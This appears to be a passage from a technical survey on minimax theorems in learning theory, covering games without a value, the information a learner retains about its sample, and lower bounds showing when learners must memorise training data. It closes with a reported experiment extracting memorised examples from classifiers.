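*Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (Daskalakis and Golowich, 2021) extends the theorem to real-valued payoffs. The obstacle to the theorem is then an infinite triangle of payoffs whose two halves differ by a fixed margin, with much less variation within each half. Every game that is online learnable in the paper's sense has a value.

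### One protected species among infinitely many

A game can have a value that no strategy attains. Suppose there are infinitely many species, each of the student's predictors names exactly one as protected, and the inspector protects none. A predictor drawn uniformly from the first N is wrong about any given species with probability at most 1/N, so the value is 0. But every distribution over predictors has a positive probability of wrongly naming some species, so no distribution achieves an error of 0 on every species. Similarly, hard distributions in infinite games may approach the best lower bound without attaining it.

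This class has Littlestone dimension 1, so the point game has a value, but the game that Braverman and colleagues use for learning from counterexamples can still lack one. Suppose the species are numbered, exactly one is protected, and random counterexamples come from a distribution that gives species n probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the student names n and the protected species is m, the counterexample is n with probability 1/(1 + 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ), and it then reveals almost nothing. This probability exceeds 0.999 when m is at least n + 10 and is below 0.001 when n is at least m + 10. Each round is therefore approximately a game of "guess the larger number".

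If the learner knows the distribution over targets, it can name a species that almost certainly comes well after the protected one. The counterexample then almost always reveals the protected species, and the learner names it in the second round. Yet for every learner and every number k, some target makes the game last at least k rounds with probability close to 1, because nature can choose a species far beyond those that the learner is likely to name first. No distribution over targets can prove this lower bound, because the target must be chosen after the learner.

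Each target still takes finitely many rounds on average. A student who names species 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on passes species m after about log₂ m rounds and then usually learns the answer at once. But no single limit on the average number of rounds holds for every target, as one does for the finite class.

### Data distributions that cannot be averaged

The theorem can also fail on a finite domain if one player's set of strategies isn't convex. This happens when the payoff is the amount of information a learner retains about its sample.

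The measure is the mutual information I between the sample and the predictor, in bits. A learner that retains few bits about its sample is unlikely to overfit. With m examples, the probability that its error on new data differs from its error on the sample by more than ε is at most of order I/(mε²). In *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning*, Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff study how few bits a class allows when the learner must output a member of the class that fits the whole sample. For thresholds, such a learner has to put its cut between the longest fish thrown back and the shortest fish kept.

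Suppose lengths are b-bit numbers. A learner that always cuts just above the longest fish thrown back reveals that fish's length and nothing about the shortest fish kept. Cutting at the shortest fish kept does the reverse. Bassily and colleagues proved a combinatorial lemma that rules out a good compromise between the two. Whatever the learner's rule, there is a length r such that, when one of the two fish has length r, there are about b/2 possible lengths for the other fish that the cut tends to distinguish. Each of those lengths has its own region, separate from the others, and the cut falls in that region at least half the time. The cut therefore reveals on the order of log b bits about the other fish.

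Nature then gives r a share 1/(2m) of the catch, divides another 1/(2m) among the b/2 lengths, and puts the rest on one extreme length. A sample of m fish contains exactly one fish of length r and one from the group with probability at least 1/(16e), or about 2.3%. The bound includes this constant as a factor but still grows without limit as b grows.

Here nature chooses r after seeing the learner. A learner that knows the catch in advance can mark its median, quartiles, eighths and so on, then cut at the coarsest mark that fits the sample. With 100 fish, the gap where the cut must lie typically covers about 2% of the catch. For a given limit, only a few marks can be the coarsest in such a gap, so the cut carries a constant number of bits regardless of b.

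In *Average-Case Information Complexity of Learning*, Nachum and Yehudayoff (2018) describe this as a game without an equilibrium and point out that the missing condition is convexity. Suppose one catch contains only short fish and another only long fish. If nature tosses a coin to choose between them, every sample is all short or all long. The average of the two catches is also a possible catch, but its samples usually contain both kinds. No single catch produces the same distribution of samples as the coin toss, so the sample distributions that nature can generate by picking one catch do not form a convex set, and the minimax theorem doesn't apply.

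The fix is to let nature choose a distribution over data distributions and secretly draw one from it. The payoff is then the average number of bits the learner retains, which is linear in nature's chosen distribution. A learner that uses a hidden coin to choose between two others retains at most the average of what those two retain, and on a finite domain the learners form a compact set, so Sion's theorem applies. This change doesn't raise any learner's worst case, but it gives nature a single strategy that forces every learner to retain on the order of log b bits on average.

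Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff need this single strategy to combine problems. They show that if a learner must learn the minimum lengths for d harbours at once, the bits add up to order d log b. Nature draws a catch for each harbour independently and mixes them in equal shares. To analyse one harbour, the proof treats the fish from all the others as the learner's own coin tosses, which gives a randomised learner for that harbour alone. If the bad catch depended on the learner, this step would be circular, because the learner for the first harbour depends on the catches in the others. A distribution that is hard for every learner avoids this because it can be fixed before the learner is chosen.

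The hard distribution depends on the number of examples, but the number of fish from each harbour is random. The proof therefore uses a distribution that is hard on average over sample sizes between half and one and a half times the expected number. This weakens the bound by only a constant factor.

Nachum and Yehudayoff instead average the payoff over all targets in the class, so nature chooses only the distribution over inputs. They also let nature use any distribution over samples that doesn't depend on the order of the examples, which makes its set of strategies convex. The resulting game has a value of order d log m, where d is the VC dimension and m the number of examples. So one learner, without knowing the input distribution, retains few bits on at least half of the targets. As with the privacy bounds, a large lower bound requires nature to choose the input distribution based on the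 target.

### When a learner has to memorise

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, also randomise over data distributions, but they write down the hard distribution explicitly, so they need only the averaging direction. An explicit distribution also lets them use a stricter measure, which counts only the bits that the predictor reveals about the sample to an observer who already knows the data distribution exactly. These bits concern only the noise and chance features of that particular sample.

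In one problem, the learner has to predict the next symbol of a text. Each of N sources has a secret string of d random bits. An example names a source and gives its string up to a random position, with each bit flipped with a small probability. The label is the next bit, also possibly flipped. If there are as many examples as sources, about 37% of the examples are the only ones from their source. The learner cannot tell which bits in these examples are wrong or where a test example will cut the string, so to predict well it has to keep nearly all of those bits.

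A calculation like the one for augmented index shows that, with one source and no flipped bits, a learner whose error is within ε of the best possible retains at least (1 − H(2ε))(d + 1)/2 bits, where (d + 1)/2 is the average length of what it saw and H is the same entropy function. For ε = 0.01 that is 86% of the example. With n examples of d bits and flipped bits, a learner close to the best possible error must retain on the order of nd bits about its sample, even as measured by an observer who knows every secret string. If the learner knew the strings, it could ignore the sample and retain nothing, so here too no single data distribution is hard.

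The same idea gives a stronger bound for thresholds on b-bit numbers. Half the data are binary-search points, as in the privacy bound, and the other half are similar points for random limits. A learner that sees one example must retain on the order of b bits, compared with log b in the earlier results. The bound also applies to any learner with nearly the best possible average error, even if its predictor is outside the class.

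The argument holds only for small samples, because with on the order of N log N examples, every source probably appears more than once. In some of these problems, a learner with enough data can output an exponentially smaller predictor. The representation dimension from the privacy bounds does not capture this effect. It limits how short a predictor's description can be, but a learner with plenty of data can meet that limit with a predictor that depends only on the data distribution and reveals nothing specific about the sample.

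Mutual information does not show whether anyone could extract the memorised bits in practice, so Brown and colleagues tested an attack on classifiers trained on artificial data. The training set had 500 examples with 1,000 binary features each, drawn from 500 equally likely classes. In each class, about 17% of the features had fixed values and the rest were random. The attack targeted examples that were the only ones from their class. The attacker knew the example's label and could query the trained classifier. The attack changed one feature at a time, keeping whichever value raised the classifier's probability for that label. It recovered every bit of these examples from logistic regression, including the random features that are useless for classification. A variant that took a majority vote over random starting points recovered 97.7% of the bits from a neural network with one hidden layer.
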